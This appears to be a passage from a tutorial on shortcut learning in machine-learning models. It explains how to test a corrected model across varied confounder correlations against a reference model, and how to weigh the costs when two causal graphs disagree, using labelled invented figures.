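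The intervention makes this much stronger evidence of use than a heat map, but it doesn't settle whether the model should use the feature. Another model gave lower probabilities of malignancy for images of the face and scalp than for plain skin. Janizek and colleagues treat this as a possible cause of missed diagnoses. But a lesion's location might be a valid predictor if the risk differs between body sites and that difference is stable. Deciding this requires data on the actual risk at each site, which the experiment did not include. Janizek and colleagues describe the method as a way of generating hypotheses for people to check.

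### Testing the corrected model

A successful correction should usually reduce accuracy on data like the training data, because the shortcut was informative there. In the earlier example with one core signal, removing Z lowers accuracy on such data from 90% to 80% without losing any valid signal. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of the drop whether the correction also damaged the core signal.

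A better test varies the correlation and compares the model with a reference:

1. Resample the test data so that Y and Z agree in, say, 90%, 50% and 10% of cases. Keep the label's frequency fixed, and leave the cases within each combination of Y and Z unchanged.
2. Train a reference model of the same type on unconfounded data, either collected that way or built by balancing or weighting where the graph allows it.
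3. Measure both models on all the test sets.

If both labels are equally common, accuracy at agreement rate q is

q × (accuracy where Y and Z match) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where they differ)

This is a straight line. Its slope shows how much the model still relies on Z, and its height relative to the reference shows how much valid signal is left. The figures in the following table are invented:

| Model | Y and Z agree in 90% (as in training) | Agree in 50% | Agree in 10% |
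|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Reference, trained on unconfounded data | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Successful correction | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Incomplete correction | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| Correction that destroyed valid signal | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Choosing by the first column alone would favor the incomplete correction over the successful one. Constant accuracy is also not enough to distinguish the successful correction from the destructive one, because even a model that gives every case the same label has constant accuracy, at 50%.

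Makar and colleagues also trained models on unconfounded bird photographs, and all of these were robust to the shifts, as a reference should be.

The cat and dog networks in *Feature salience* are a real example, though the study was not testing a correction. The network trained on confounded images had an AUROC of 0.92 on similarly confounded images and 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The network trained on balanced images scored 0.89 on both. It scored lower on the confounded images mostly because it ignored the watermark. It lost almost no valid signal, since it scored 0.89 on images without watermarks, compared with 0.90 for a network trained only on such images.

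Mismatched cases are rare, so estimates of accuracy on them are imprecise. If Y and Z agree in 90% of 1,000 test cases, only 100 are mismatched, and an accuracy of 80% on those has a standard error of four percentage points. Developers should collect more mismatched cases and repeat the training several times, since results can vary considerably between runs.

The reference can also be misleading. Balancing does not suit a confounded causal-direction task, where it is better to use data with randomly assigned Z, such as the reviews with artificial suffixes. If the reference's accuracy changes with q, the data may contain an entangled part or a second shortcut. If Z is a necessary feature such as "not", the developer should add the relabelled edits to the test and check that the model changes its answer when people change theirs.

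When a correction fails, the pattern of failure can suggest why. Schrouff and colleagues came to suspect another confounder in the blond-hair task this way, without a full causal graph. They considered three explanations for the gap that balancing left between groups: a poor representation, an entangled part, or another confounder. Pretraining did not clearly close the gap in error rates, which was evidence against a poor representation. They expected a conditional penalty to make performance plateau if a part was entangled, and to lower worst-group accuracy if there was another confounder. Worst-group accuracy fell, as they expected with another confounder. This is suggestive at best, since several small problems could produce the same pattern.

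### When two plausible graphs disagree

Sometimes the tests leave two graphs standing, and Z is valid under one and a shortcut under the other. The developer can then calculate what each mistake would cost. In the sleep example, one option is to keep using sleep, predicting a 40% risk for poor sleepers and 10% for everyone else. The other is to ignore sleep and give everyone the original base rate of 25%. The table shows the average squared gap between the predicted and true risk in the noisy city:

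| | Poor sleep causes depression | Depression causes poor sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Use sleep | 0 | 0.0137 |
| Ignore sleep | 0.0225 | 0.0024 |

Wrongly ignoring sleep adds 0.0225 to the error, while wrongly using it adds 0.0137 − 0.0024 = 0.0113, about half as much. Using sleep therefore has the lower expected error if there is at least a one-in-three chance that poor sleep is the cause, and it also has the lower worst-case error. A different shift could easily reverse this, for instance if treatment made depressed people in the new city sleep better than everyone else.

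The graphs may also imply different penalties. The developer can then train one model with each penalty and test both models across the range of correlations, using test data constructed separately under each graph.

A report on the sleep model should state that the disagreement is about the direction of the arrow between sleep and depression, give the verdict for each direction, and include the table of costs. It should also say what evidence would settle the disagreement. A sample of 200 poor sleepers from the noisy city would probably be enough, because the two graphs predict depression rates of 40% and 27%, and the standard error would be about three percentage points. A rate well outside that range would suggest that both graphs are wrong.
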